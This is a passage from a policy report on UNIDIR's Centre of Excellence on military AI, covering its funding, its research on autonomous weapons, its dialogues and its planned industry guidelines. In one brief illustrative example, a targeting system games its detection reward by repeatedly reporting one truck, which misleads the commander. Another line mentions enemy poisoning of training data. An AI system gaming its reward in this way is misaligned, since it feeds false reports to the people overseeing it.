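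In its invitation to the reception, UNIDIR also promised speeches by "selected representatives of our founding partners", but it did not name the partners or explain what they had done to become founding partners. They could be governments that gave money, universities that lent researchers or companies that offered expertise. UNIDIR acknowledges supporters with logos on the Centre's page, but the logos do not show how much an organisation gave or what it asked for in return. The label "founding partner" is therefore weak evidence that an organisation funded or influenced the Centre.

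### The visit to Beijing

Geiss visited Beijing from 30 June to 3 July 2026, two weeks after the launch. There, UNIDIR signed a partnership agreement with Tsinghua University, formalising its long-standing cooperation with the university's Centre for International Security and Strategy. Xiao Qian, that centre's deputy director, is a member of RAISE. In its account of the visit, UNIDIR (2026) also presents its hosting of Lefeng Zheng, a fellow on the Centre of Excellence's eight-person team, as part of this relationship.

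The agreement is between UNIDIR and a university and does not make the Chinese government a partner of the Centre. UNIDIR mentions no payment by either side. On the same trip, Geiss met officials including Lu Kang, a vice-minister in the Communist Party's international department, and staff of the foreign ministry's disarmament department. He told his hosts that the Centre could help governments build expertise. He also met Dai Huaicheng, who heads the secretariat of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and sits on UNIDIR's Board of Trustees. UNIDIR also visited two AI companies.

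Such contacts are valuable to the Centre because China has a large army and a strong AI industry, and researchers in Geneva cannot learn much about either without talking to people in Beijing. The Tsinghua agreement could lead to joint studies on, for example, how officers in different countries would interpret an AI-generated warning of attack. UNIDIR would need similar access in Washington, Moscow and other capitals for these studies to be balanced.

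UNIDIR's account of the visit also shows how diplomacy can affect an institute's language. UNIDIR writes that the themes of the talks "are also emphasized by the Global Governance Initiative", a diplomatic programme that China's government promotes. The remark may be politeness towards a host, and one sentence in a news item does not show that China influences the institute's research. But officials in rival governments will notice such sentences, and the Centre needs those officials to regard it as neutral.

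### Could donors steer the research?

Governments that fund UNIDIR also buy and use military AI, and some of them oppose new legal limits on it. Microsoft, the only company among the donors in 2025, gave $250,000, more than France or the United States. A sceptic might doubt that the Centre will publish research that embarrasses its donors.

A donor can influence the research by choosing which questions to fund, without changing any conclusions. If several governments pay for studies of testing and none pays for a study of whether armies should use AI to select people as targets, the Centre may publish excellent, honest work on testing and nothing on targeting. Earmarking makes this possible, and in 2025 donors earmarked 93 per cent of their money at least softly. Researchers might also avoid a subject themselves because they know a grant is about to expire. Outsiders would find this very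 hard to detect, because researchers do not publish lists of the subjects they chose to avoid.

UNIDIR cites its autonomy as the basis for its independent research in its reports to the General Assembly. The trustees must approve the programme of work, so no donor can add a project on its own. The regular budget pays Geiss's salary, so he does not depend on any one donor for it. He appears to use this freedom, since he has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons that two of his institute's funders, the United States and Russia, oppose.

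These protections work best against direct orders. They don't stop a dissatisfied government from declining to renew its grant, and they don't provide money for subjects that no donor wants to support. UNIDIR's autonomy is also under some pressure inside the UN. As part of the Secretary-General's UN80 reforms, which aim to make the UN cheaper and more efficient, UNIDIR has offered to align its strategy more closely with the UN's disarmament office, but insists that it will keep the autonomy its statute guarantees.

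UNIDIR also argues that its wide range of donors, from every region and including all five nuclear powers, reflects and reinforces its independence. This argument has some merit, because Russia and the United States want different things from the institute, and it could lose either contribution without much damage to its budget. But its funding is less evenly spread than the total of 44 donors might suggest. Cameroon gave only $620, while losing the European Union's or Germany's contribution would force UNIDIR to cut staff or projects.

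Seven of the eight largest donors in 2025 were European, and the other was Canada. If donors influence the Centre's agenda, that influence is therefore more likely to come from European ministries than from Moscow, Beijing or Washington. It would probably favour the subjects those ministries consider important, so the Centre may study the problems of advanced European armies more closely than, say, the cheap armed drones that militias use against African or Asian soldiers.

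UNIDIR could answer much of this criticism by publishing who pays for each of the Centre's projects, how tightly each donor has earmarked its money and who sits on the advisory council. It already publishes the exact amount each donor gives to the institute, so it would only be extending an existing practice. Readers of a study on testing targeting software, for example, could then check whether a government that uses such software had paid for the study.

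## What earlier UNIDIR research does the Centre build on?

UNIDIR began studying autonomous weapons in 2013, thirteen years before it launched the Centre. Its researchers first helped diplomats work out what autonomy in a weapon means. Later they studied the software that shapes military decisions before anyone fires a weapon.

UNIDIR's main reports each help to explain how military software could misidentify a target, and they suggest different ways to prevent this. For example, an army might buy software that compares drone video with intercepted phone calls and recommends targets to a commander. The software could mark a lorry carrying irrigation pipes on a farm track as a rocket launcher, and the commander might have a few minutes to decide whether to attack.

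### The papers on autonomous weapons, 2014–2018

In 2014 many governments did not know what they needed to understand before choosing a policy on autonomous weapons. Some campaigners wanted a ban on "killer robots", while others preferred to wait and see. That March, UNIDIR brought together experts in law, ethics, AI and military strategy for three days. *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) resulted from that meeting. It was the first in a series of short UNIDIR papers and recommended no specific policy.

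UNIDIR mainly argued that autonomy belongs to particular functions, not to a machine as a whole. A drone may navigate by itself while a person selects its targets. UNIDIR therefore advised states to decide which functions worried them, and in what conditions, before attempting general definitions. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since 1980. Such guns work with little or no real-time human control, but they caused little debate because they defend ships against objects in fairly empty surroundings. The same autonomy would be much harder to accept in a crowded city.

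UNIDIR also doubted that having a person "in the loop" guarantees a careful decision, because machines already collected and interpreted much of the data behind a human order to fire. If the commander sees only a red marker on a map, her approval adds little. UNIDIR suggested that states discuss "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, an idea it credited to the campaign group Article 36. In the farm lorry example, this would mean giving the commander enough information and time to reject the recommendation.

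UNIDIR's second paper was about meaningful human control. CNAS (2014), an American think tank, quoted its conclusion that the concept offered a way to approach the discussion but did not solve the technical, legal and moral questions. UNIDIR had not invented the concept, but delegates often mentioned it at the 2014 meetings on autonomous weapons. In 2025, UNIDIR researchers reported that states still disagreed over what "meaningful" requires and whether "control" is the right word.

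The later papers covered weapons at sea, ethics, accidents, cyber operations, definitions, machine learning and biased algorithms, according to UNIDIR's annotated list, *Publications on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Military Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The 2016 paper on accidents, the most directly relevant to the commander, argued that pairing people with machines would not be enough to prevent unintended harm.

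### The turn to military AI as a whole

UNIDIR widened its research in 2020 with a report on AI in military decision-making. The report covered software that recommends targets and other systems that fall between autonomous weapons and the civilian software armies use for tasks such as transport.

From September 2020 to June 2021 UNIDIR ran regional table-top exercises, in which 198 experts from 75 countries discussed the effects of adding autonomy to different steps of an attack. In a 2021 study, Arthur Holland Michel explained why battlefield data make some software failures inevitable, though an army can't know which failure will come next. In 2023 Sarah Grand-Clément examined how AI could help with 18 military tasks beyond selecting and attacking targets.

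UNIDIR continued to support the diplomats who negotiate on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it updated a comparison of the proposals that states had submitted to the expert group, arranged under eleven themes. Delegates could use the comparison to find common ground between rival drafts.

### Puscas's classification of risks

By 2023 diplomats were discussing many dangers of AI, but they had no common way to sort them or to see how one could lead to another. Ioana Puscas tried to provide one in *AI and International Security* (2023), drawing on technical and policy literature and interviews with seven experts, including the AI safety researchers Helen Toner and Dan Hendrycks. She found six classes of risk, and the right-hand column below shows how they apply to the targeting software.

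| Class of risk | What it covers | Possible result for the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Faults in how a system learns or works | Software trained in summer mistakes a snow-covered lorry for a launcher |
| Cybersecurity | Deliberate attacks on a system | An enemy corrupts the training data so that launchers look like farm vehicles |
| Human–machine interaction | Too much or too little trust in a system | She approves the target without watching the video |
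| Miscalculation | Bad intelligence that distorts decisions about force | Her superiors take the lorry for the start of an offensive |
| Escalation | AI that makes a conflict spread or intensify | The strike kills people from a neighbouring country, which retaliates |
| Proliferation | The spread of AI, or of weapons that AI helps people make | An armed group copies and adapts the software |

The first three classes concern the technology and its users, and the others concern global security. Puscas stresses that risks in one class can contribute to risks in another. For example, developers might reward a system for every military truck it detects, and the system might learn to circle one truck and report it repeatedly. If nobody noticed, a commander could believe she faced a convoy.

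The project's larger aim was to prepare for confidence-building measures, which states take to reduce mistrust and misunderstanding, for instance by exchanging information or accepting limits on some military activities. Puscas describes an incident in which such a measure could help. An army sends a surveillance drone along a disputed border, and its navigation software fails over a confusing landscape of lakes, mountains and villages. The drone accidentally crosses the border, and the neighbouring country may take it for an attack.

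Suppose the two countries had agreed to tell each other about such flights. The first would announce the dates and the area, and say that the drone was unarmed and steered itself. When it strayed, officers would telephone their counterparts, who could compare the call with the announcement. The drone would still have malfunctioned, but the neighbour would have reason to believe it was an accident and wait before shooting. CNAS (2021) made the same general case for notifications, arguing that all countries share an interest in avoiding unintended war.

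Such an agreement has weaknesses, because armies rarely want to announce surveillance flights, and a government planning a real incursion could announce a harmless flight as cover. It would work best between rivals who fear an accident more than they value secrecy. They could adapt an existing agreement of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, as Miotto proposes in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*.

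Puscas chose not to propose measures in the 2023 study because she thought states and others concerned should shape them. In the next phase, UNIDIR asked national representatives for their views through a workshop and surveys, which Puscas reported in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The same year, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a REAIM summit document, encouraged confidence-building measures. Its successor, *Pathways to Action* (2026), named miscalculation, bias, loss of control and escalation as risks. These passages clearly overlap with Puscas's work, but they do not credit UNIDIR, and others had already made similar proposals.

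### What different regions wanted in 2024

Governments will not agree on measures to govern military AI if they worry about different things. Before the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul in September 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea organised five regional consultations with local partners. Yasmin Afina attended all five for UNIDIR, and her paper *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024) compares what she heard.

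| Region | Place and date in 2024 | A prominent concern |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Singapore, 27 February | Security and sovereignty at sea |
| South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia | Istanbul, 23 May | Holding armed groups to account |
| Europe and North America | Online, 30 May | Binding or voluntary rules |
| Africa | Nairobi, 6 June | A common African position that reflects local conditions |
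| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago, 14 June | Organised crime and human rights |

The participants included officials, researchers and staff of defence universities. Afina found broad agreement that AI offers armies real benefits, that armies must obey international law when they use it, and that people must remain accountable. States also wanted more training, regional discussion and contact with companies and other outside experts.

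They disagreed about what should come next. Some wanted a new treaty on military AI, some wanted to deal with autonomous weapons first, and others thought existing law was enough. They also disagreed about whether to hold the discussion inside the UN. States in three regions were concerned about armed groups but approached the problem differently. Latin American governments connected it with crime and human rights law, while those at the Istanbul meeting asked how anyone could investigate such groups and hold them liable. Afina argues that these differences need not prevent cooperation if states understand the reasons for them. This is plausible for training and local guidelines, but much less so for a treaty that some governments want and others reject.

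The consultations add another explanation for the mistake about the lorry. Many states buy AI from abroad and lack local data, so the supplier may never have trained the software on farm vehicles from the buyer's country. Some participants also feared that officers would rely too heavily on such software and escalate a conflict because of its output. Asian states wanted thorough acceptance tests in local conditions before armies used imported systems. Such a test on local farm roads could have revealed the problem with the pipes. States in several regions also wanted compulsory training.

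Afina's 2024 study informed the discussion around the Seoul summit, and she repeated the exercise after another round of consultations in 2025. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) focuses more on practice, including how to gain assurance that systems work and how to respond to incidents. One frustrating weakness of the 2024 study is that Afina often writes that states "generally" agreed without giving numbers or naming the countries that did not, so readers can't tell how widely a view was held. Leaving out names may have made officials more willing to speak openly.

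### The road map of July 2025

UNIDIR drew this research together after the General Assembly, in resolution 79/239, asked for views on military AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten recommendations for governments, regional organisations and armed forces.

The road map summarises UNIDIR's earlier research and its discussions with states and experts, and involved no new survey or experiment. Its reference list contains 18 UNIDIR publications. The section for outside publications has one entry, which two UNIDIR researchers wrote. Most of the evidence for the road map, which its subtitle calls "evidence-based", comes from the institute's own work.

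The road map begins with the meaning of "military". In some countries soldiers mainly prepare for war, while in others they also guard borders, fight organised crime or deliver aid after floods. The road map therefore separates armed conflict from three other settings: operations that may require force, such as counter-piracy, support for national security, and assistance such as disaster relief. Different legal rules apply to the targeting software when an army moves it from a battlefield to a border patrol.

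The paper then discusses the uses of military AI, which could include helping commanders obey the law. Software might combine a bomb's blast radius, the local population density and the time of day to advise whether a strike would cause excessive harm to civilians. The idea is attractive, but the paper supports it with an earlier UNIDIR briefing note and cites no trial in which software gave officers better legal advice.

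The road map sorts the problems into three groups: technological challenges, security challenges, and legal, policy and ethical challenges. The farm lorry case could involve all three. The army may have tested the software in a desert and then used it in snow, where good results from the desert are weak evidence that it will work. The commander may be unable to find out why the software marked the lorry. If her enemy also uses very fast systems, the two sides could escalate before anyone has time to intervene. Afterwards, investigators may struggle to divide responsibility between the officers and the supplier.

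| Recommendation | Who should act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start a UN process on military AI | UN member states | Agree on common principles |
| Use regional organisations | Bodies such as the African Union | Write guidelines for local conditions |
| Hold talks between regions | Regional organisations | Exchange lessons between Europe and Africa |
| Adopt a national strategy | Governments | Decide which uses to pursue or avoid |
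| Create oversight bodies and reviews | Governments | Have an ethics board examine high-risk projects |
| Improve transparency and accountability | Governments and defence organisations | Keep records that investigators can check |
| Improve data | Defence organisations and regulators | Verify data before using a system |
| Manage systems from design to disposal | Defence organisations and contractors | Provide a way for people to override a system |
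| Train people | Defence organisations, with companies and schools | Practise with AI while an opponent interferes |
| Revise military guidelines | Defence organisations and military leaders | Update the rules of engagement |

The first recommendation, a UN process, has the most parts. States would begin with common principles and might later turn them into voluntary norms, while remaining free to negotiate binding rules on particular uses. A general framework would, according to the paper, let specialist groups concentrate on their own subjects. But supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons might fear that governments that dislike binding rules would point to the principles and say they had done enough. States have so far taken only a first step, the informal exchanges of June 2026.

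The national recommendations would help the commander more. Before using the software, her army would check its data, review its legality and test it in the conditions where she would fight. She would practise rejecting false recommendations, and her rules of engagement would make clear that she remained responsible for the attack. If she noticed the pipes in time, the army would record the near miss. Another suggestion is for states to set up an international mechanism for reporting such incidents, so that other armies could learn from them.

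These are sensible steps, but the road map leaves the hardest choices to governments. It sets no error rate above which an army should stop using a system, and gives no costs or deadlines. A ministry with two officials working on AI could not carry out seven national reforms at once and would need to know which to start with. The road map also recommends openness only "to the extent that security allows", which lets a secretive government decide how much to reveal.

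To get this analysis to governments, UNIDIR invited all regional groups to online briefings in December 2024 and wrote a note to help states prepare their views before the UN's deadline of 11 April 2025 (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025). It also sent the UN its own submission, with passages almost identical to those in the road map. States therefore had easy access to the ideas, though this doesn't show how many adopted them.

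### What the evidence can support

UNIDIR's greatest strength is its access to officials and experts from many countries. A university researcher would struggle to assemble participants from 75 countries or attend government consultations in five regions. This access makes the studies good evidence of what governments hope for, fear and disagree about, including governments that research on military AI rarely covers.

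They are much weaker evidence of how military AI performs. UNIDIR's researchers worked mainly from meetings, interviews and published texts, without access to classified systems or tests of deployed ones. Afina noted in 2024 that information about the concrete effects of AI in defence was still limited. The road map acknowledges that secrecy makes any detailed discussion of AI in nuclear command partly speculative. Puscas's drone incident is hypothetical, although she based it on published technical research.

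This limits the advice that UNIDIR can give. Its research explains convincingly why a commander might accept a false target, but can't show how often this would happen. If it happened once in a thousand recommendations, better training might be enough, but if it happened once in ten, the army should probably stop using the software. UNIDIR's habit of citing its own reports does not help, because a claim can appear in several of them without anyone having tested it again.

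Some of the technical analysis is also becoming outdated. Puscas noted in 2023 that newer systems, such as large language models, could handle unfamiliar conditions better but needed additional safety tests. In 2025 the road map still described agentic AI as "on the horizon", whereas the Centre has made it an early research priority.

The incident-reporting mechanism in the road map could provide some of the missing evidence, but armies will be reluctant to share their failures. It would be easier for the Centre to start with a simulation in which officers from several countries use unclassified targeting software that makes some false recommendations, and count how many of these the officers reject. This would not reproduce the pressure of a real war, but it would give the Centre its own figures on a danger that UNIDIR has so far mostly described without numbers.

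## What did UNIDIR's earlier meetings with governments, companies and experts achieve?

Between 2024 and 2026 UNIDIR brought officials, engineers and researchers together in a standing roundtable called RAISE and at two large conferences. The meetings gave people from rival countries a place to discuss military AI, and UNIDIR passed some of their ideas on to diplomats. It is much harder to show that any government changed its policy as a result.

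### RAISE

UNIDIR and Microsoft launched RAISE, the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, in March 2024 at a meeting in Bellagio, Italy. Most participants came from companies and research institutes, and a few from governments (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024). They reviewed how armies use AI and chose six priority areas for further work. UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024), published before the REAIM summit in Seoul that September, sets out recommendations for each area.

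| Priority area | One of the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Knowledge base | UNIDIR should keep a lexicon of how states define terms such as "autonomy" |
| Trust building | States should identify "red lines", based on evidence |
| Human element | Armies should include the cost of human involvement when they develop, buy and use AI |
| Data practices | Legal reviews should continue as a system changes |
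| Life cycle management | Buyers and suppliers should have guidelines for procurement |
| Destabilization | States, companies and others should adopt norms, voluntary or binding |

Afina and Persi Paoli thought universal definitions were unachievable, and noted that the expert group on autonomous weapons had struggled with them in its early years. A lexicon avoids this problem by recording how each country uses a word. Other recommendations, such as a worldwide network of scientists to develop affordable safety tools, were more ambitious and had no budgets. In June 2025, Jingjie He, a RAISE member from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, spoke about the funding problems of such platforms at a session recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025).

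UNIDIR publicly lists 26 RAISE members. Two work for UNIDIR, two for Microsoft and three for ministries in the Netherlands, Kenya and Singapore. The others include researchers, staff of the ICRC and the UN human rights office, and employees of companies such as Hitachi. Joining does not commit a member to any position on security.

UNIDIR also presented the group's work to diplomats at a session with Microsoft at the Seoul summit and another at UN headquarters on 24 October 2024, during the First Committee. According to UNIDIR's *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics*, Kenya's defence ministry and the Dutch mission sent speakers to the New York session.

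### Is RAISE the only platform of its kind?

In July 2026 UNIDIR called RAISE the "sole multistakeholder platform" with experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council and every UN regional group. The public list of members includes people at Chinese, Russian, British and American institutions but nobody at a French one, though a French expert may be among the members who chose not to be listed. The list covers all five regional groups, but Russia's Diplomatic Academy is the only institution from the Eastern European group.

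The word "sole" is harder to check, because other organisations bring together some of the same people. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) and the Strategic Foresight Group run a dialogue on nuclear risk among experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It covered AI in nuclear command in February 2025, according to GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025). The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) held broader discussions among states, companies and researchers the same year, which it summarised in *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025*.

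UNIDIR's claim may therefore be true of its exact combination of members and subject. But the distinction is narrow, and outsiders cannot confirm it while some of the members are secret.

### The conference of March 2025

UNIDIR held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva on 27 and 28 March 2025. Nearly 500 people attended in person and more than 1,000 joined online, according to *Remarks of Dr Yasmin Afina, Researcher, UNIDIR* (Afina, 2025). UNIDIR counted more than 50 speakers, who came from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and every regional group. It organised the programme mainly around RAISE's six areas.

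*Benchmark I* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026) gives the fullest account of the discussions on governance. Speakers of all kinds agreed that AI was developing faster than international rules. Several also wanted principles to be less general, with more specific guidance for the people who would have to apply them, such as procurement officers, commanders and legal advisers.

An example from the Netherlands shows why such guidance is urgent. Without waiting for a policy, tens of thousands of military personnel had started using public AI tools that were not designed for sensitive information. The defence ministry responded by developing a version cut off from the internet (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026, *Benchmark II*).

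The sharpest dispute was over human control. In a message to the conference, the UN Secretary-General said humans must always keep control of decisions about life and death. Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo argued that preserving the right human intention matters more than having a person take the final action. Afina noted another argument, that the law of armed conflict does not specifically require any human involvement.

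Davidovic also offered a way to make the dispute more productive by asking what human involvement is for, what form it should take, and at which stage of an attack it should happen, according to *Benchmark III* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026). Suppose a government requires an officer to approve every target. A signature may be enough if the purpose is to have someone to hold responsible, but if the purpose is to prevent mistakes, the officer also needs the drone video, training and several minutes to think. Two governments that both support "human control" could therefore write very different rules.

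Governments also disagreed about the obstacles to cooperation. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said Beijing regards export controls on advanced technology as an attempt to contain China's development. Pak Shun Ng of Singapore's defence ministry criticised training that covers only the risks of AI and sometimes leads towards calls for bans. He wanted governments to learn enough to judge the benefits too. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian Diplomatic Academy warned that states left out of writing norms would have a reason to contest them later.

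UNIDIR's account of these discussions calls for some caution because many of its points rest on one person's remarks. Afina and Mannsperger helpfully make this visible by naming the speaker behind most points. The passage on verifying AI agreements, for instance, relies mainly on a short talk by Joon Baek of Columbia University. His argument, which is reasonable but not a finding of the conference, was that inspectors can count chips but cannot detect AI from outside as they can nuclear activity, so states must build trust before they can verify much.

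### What UNIDIR sent on to states

The conference ended two weeks before the UN's deadline for views under resolution 79/239, so governments that took part could still use what they had heard when writing their submissions.

On 4 April Afina presented the six areas at an informal meeting of Security Council members in New York. She suggested that the Council hold a yearly session on developments in AI and encouraged governments to write national strategies.

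UNIDIR published the detailed record, the three Benchmark papers, in June 2026, fourteen months after the submission deadline, as preparation for its second conference. A ministry that had sent nobody to Geneva in 2025 could watch online or read UNIDIR's shorter texts, but when it wrote its submission it had no full account of who disagreed with whom.

### The conference of June 2026

The second conference directly followed the informal exchanges of June 2026, so diplomats who had spent three days hearing official positions could question engineers and investors. The first day covered technology, including agentic AI and testing, and the second covered governance. The programme included Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and employees of Palantir, Helsing and Kongsberg. One session dealt with AI-generated fake videos of prisoners of war, and another with the dangers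 that badly governed military AI poses to small island states.

The conference closed with two panels of diplomats, one with speakers from Russia, Brazil and Egypt and the other with the ambassadors of France, South Korea and China. Experts from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council took part in the conference, but the United States and Britain had no diplomats on the closing panels. UNIDIR listed no speaker from the US government. The Americans on the programme came from companies, universities and research laboratories, and a British civil servant spoke in a personal capacity.

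UNIDIR has published less about the results of this conference than about the first. In its general account, UNIDIR (2026) calls the event a catalyst for action but gives no attendance figure or points of agreement. The Benchmark papers had left very broad questions for 2026, such as what role the UN should play and who should take part.

UNIDIR's *Road to AISE26* describes four webinars held between 29 May and 15 June to prepare for the conference. They covered the most advanced AI models, the meaning of terms such as "control", the influence of smaller powers, and biological security. At the first, speakers discussed the danger of putting immature AI systems into decision-support software and proposed tools for turning policy commitments into practice. At the second, experts were still looking for the right term fifteen months after the first conference, and Adam Hepworth of the University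 of New South Wales argued for "meaningful human command" instead of "control".

UNIDIR also held an interfaith dialogue on 12 June on themes including human dignity, accountability and trust, according to Digital Watch's *Inter-faith dialogue on artificial intelligence, security and ethics* (2026). It followed up in October with *Faith-Based Perspectives on AI, Security and Ethics* (2026), which identifies where the religious perspectives converge and relates those areas to diplomatic discussions.

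### Following an idea from Bellagio to the UN

Participants at RAISE's first meeting, in Bellagio, wanted rules to cover the whole life of an AI system, an idea that later appeared in a UN report. This includes the system's retirement, which Afina and Persi Paoli called underexplored. For example, an army might sell its old targeting software to a poorer country, whose officers would not know how the previous owner had used it or how out of date its data were. Clear rules for retiring a system could require the seller to disclose this, or could block the sale.

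Afina repeated the idea to Security Council members in April 2025 and recommended "robust decommissioning protocols". In UNIDIR's submission to the UN in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues also advised armed forces to manage systems from design to disposal. Later that year, in a report to the General Assembly on science and technology, the Secretary-General called a "whole-of-life approach" to military AI critical and named decommissioning as the last stage.

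The idea can be reliably traced from RAISE to UNIDIR's submission, because Afina and Persi Paoli worked on RAISE and wrote or co-wrote the later texts. It is only plausible that the UN then took the idea from the submission. The UN had received it, and the wording is similar, but others were promoting the same idea. The Global Commission on REAIM was preparing its own guidance on the life cycle of military AI, which the UN's disarmament chief later welcomed, according to HCSS's *Responsible by design*. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how AI also appeared on the agendas of many forums in 2025. UN officials could therefore have encountered the idea in several places.

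UNIDIR promised in 2024 to lead work on the lexicon. At the 2025 conference, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said it was needed because a single Chinese term covered both "AI safety" and "AI security", which had caused lasting confusion in talks between Chinese and American experts. When UNIDIR launched the Centre in June 2026, the lexicon was still on the list of planned products.

### Do unofficial talks matter if they bind nobody?

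Xiao's example is also a good argument for unofficial dialogue. An American might propose talks on AI security, meaning protection against hackers, and a Chinese colleague might prepare to discuss accidents. Experts can discover the misunderstanding without embarrassing their governments, then warn diplomats before formal talks begin.

Such meetings also include companies, which develop much of the technology that armies adapt. Yuyin Liu of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association told the 2025 conference that the Pentagon's Project Maven reportedly began with a commercial image-recognition algorithm. In UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025), Gosia Loy, UNIDIR's co-deputy head, called the technology community's involvement "absolutely indispensable".

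Companies have their own interests, however. Advai, which works on testing AI for defence, helped fund the 2025 conference. Its head of defence told the audience that rigorous testing was necessary, and in 2026 he returned to present the company's evaluation product. He may well be right about testing, but a customer should also get advice from someone independent of the company.

Smaller and poorer states also benefit, because they can speak without first building a large AI industry. Baudouin Ngah Akoh of the UN Development Programme thought it was not enough for African states to be included in the discussion. He wanted them to have the knowledge and infrastructure to shape it themselves, which a two-day meeting in Geneva cannot provide.

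The main objection is that agreement among experts creates no obligations. A Chinese academic and an American professor might agree that AI should never launch a nuclear weapon, but neither can give orders to an army. Even official talks face this difficulty. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury point to the reluctance of great powers to develop norms together. People who attend such conferences are also probably more willing to cooperate than the officials who stay away.

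The objection is correct, but it would be unfair to judge RAISE as a treaty negotiation. Unofficial talks are worthwhile if they give negotiators better wording, expose misunderstandings or help an army write a better contract. UNIDIR has good evidence that people attended and talked, but much less that they used what they learned. A delegation quoting a RAISE paper in a negotiation, or a ministry changing its purchasing rules after a conference, would be stronger evidence of that.

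### What the Centre keeps and what it changes

The Centre inherits RAISE and the conference, along with unfinished work that includes the lexicon and RAISE's call for norms for companies. UNIDIR has taken up that call in the Industry Framework.

The biggest change is that the Centre has no end date, whereas RAISE began as a multi-year project with one company as its partner. The Centre also covers security beyond the armed forces from the start, which RAISE had planned to do gradually.

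The new Forum, like RAISE, brings governments, companies and researchers together. UNIDIR will need to give them different jobs, or the same busy people will attend two sets of meetings on the same subjects. RAISE's smaller group could, for example, draft a guide to retiring old AI systems, and the Forum could then ask armies and suppliers whether they would use it. The Centre should also publish its records faster. A short list of agreements and disputes, published within a month of each conference, would reach diplomats while they could still use it.

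## What does UNIDIR ask of companies that supply military AI?

UNIDIR wants companies that supply military AI to follow the Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain (the Industry Framework), a set of voluntary guidelines it is writing with the UN human rights office (OHCHR). UNIDIR was still working on the guidelines in late October 2026, but their aims and legal sources are public and give a fair idea of their contents.

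In *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that governments need a shared framework for the industry because companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before an army deploys it. A commander who rejects a false target still cannot fix the training data behind it.

### Is the text final?

UNIDIR and OHCHR launched the Framework at the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026. In its news item on the summit, UNIDIR wrote as though the guidelines already existed but also asked for collaborators to help develop them, so the launch evidently marked the start of drafting.

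Later statements support this reading. On its project page, last updated in August, UNIDIR calls the Framework "proposed" and describes it in the future tense. The page lists aims and contributors but no provisions. In October, UNIDIR planned to discuss the Framework's development at events during the First Committee, and Geiss told reporters that the institute was still developing it. Eight months after the launch, companies could therefore contribute to a draft but had no final text to follow.

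UNIDIR wants governments, regional organisations, companies, academics and civil society groups to write the guidelines together. Just before the launch in A Coruña, UNIDIR and OHCHR held a closed meeting with companies under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Participants discussed how customers might misuse a system and where companies still lack good ways to show that it works. According to ABC News, Geiss announced a broader round of consultations for the week of 20 October with defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors.

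Including subcontractors and investors is sensible. A small firm that labels pictures for a larger one may decide whether a tractor counts as a military vehicle, and a fund that wants a quick return may press a start-up to sell its product before it has finished testing. At UNIDIR's 2025 conference, a representative of the military software company Comand AI admitted that his firm also seeks profit and that reliability is sometimes very hard to find, UN News reported.

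### The law behind the guidelines

UNIDIR intends the guidelines to turn existing international law into practical measures for companies. OHCHR's main contribution will probably be its knowledge of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. UNIDIR also plans to build on OHCHR's B-Tech project, which applies the Principles to technology companies.

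Under the Guiding Principles, which are not a treaty, a company should identify the harm it might do to people's rights, prevent or reduce it, and account for how it has done so. This covers the company's business relationships as well as its own operations. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) adds that companies must respect international humanitarian law, and that all these responsibilities apply equally to suppliers of military AI.

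How much a company should do depends on its connection with the harm. If it causes the harm or contributes to it, it should stop and help repair the damage. If a customer causes the harm with the company's product and the company has not contributed, the company should use whatever influence it has over the customer, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. These distinctions matter for AI because several companies often build parts of the same system.

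International humanitarian law mainly binds the parties to a conflict, so the army that attacks a farm lorry has to answer for it. But company employees can also be guilty of war crimes, and civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection from attack while they do so. According to *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, AI makes such rules more relevant to suppliers because many AI systems need constant monitoring and updates while an army is using them, and an army without technical experts may rely on the supplier's advice during operations. Many suppliers are also new to the military market and are dealing with this law for the first time. They also risk being attacked. Earlier in 2026, Iran struck data centres that Amazon Web Services operated in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, although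 they provided many civilian services.

OHCHR's involvement could also correct an imbalance in the diplomatic debate. According to Joris and colleagues, delegates at the informal exchanges in June concentrated on humanitarian law and mostly treated human rights as a matter of ethics, although human rights law is also binding. A company that did the same might prepare carefully for its system's use in attacks but never ask whether a government had collected the training data through unlawful mass surveillance. By using the Guiding Principles, UNIDIR is also acting on Persi Paoli's view that military AI governance should borrow from civilian frameworks.

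### From a general-purpose model to a list of targets

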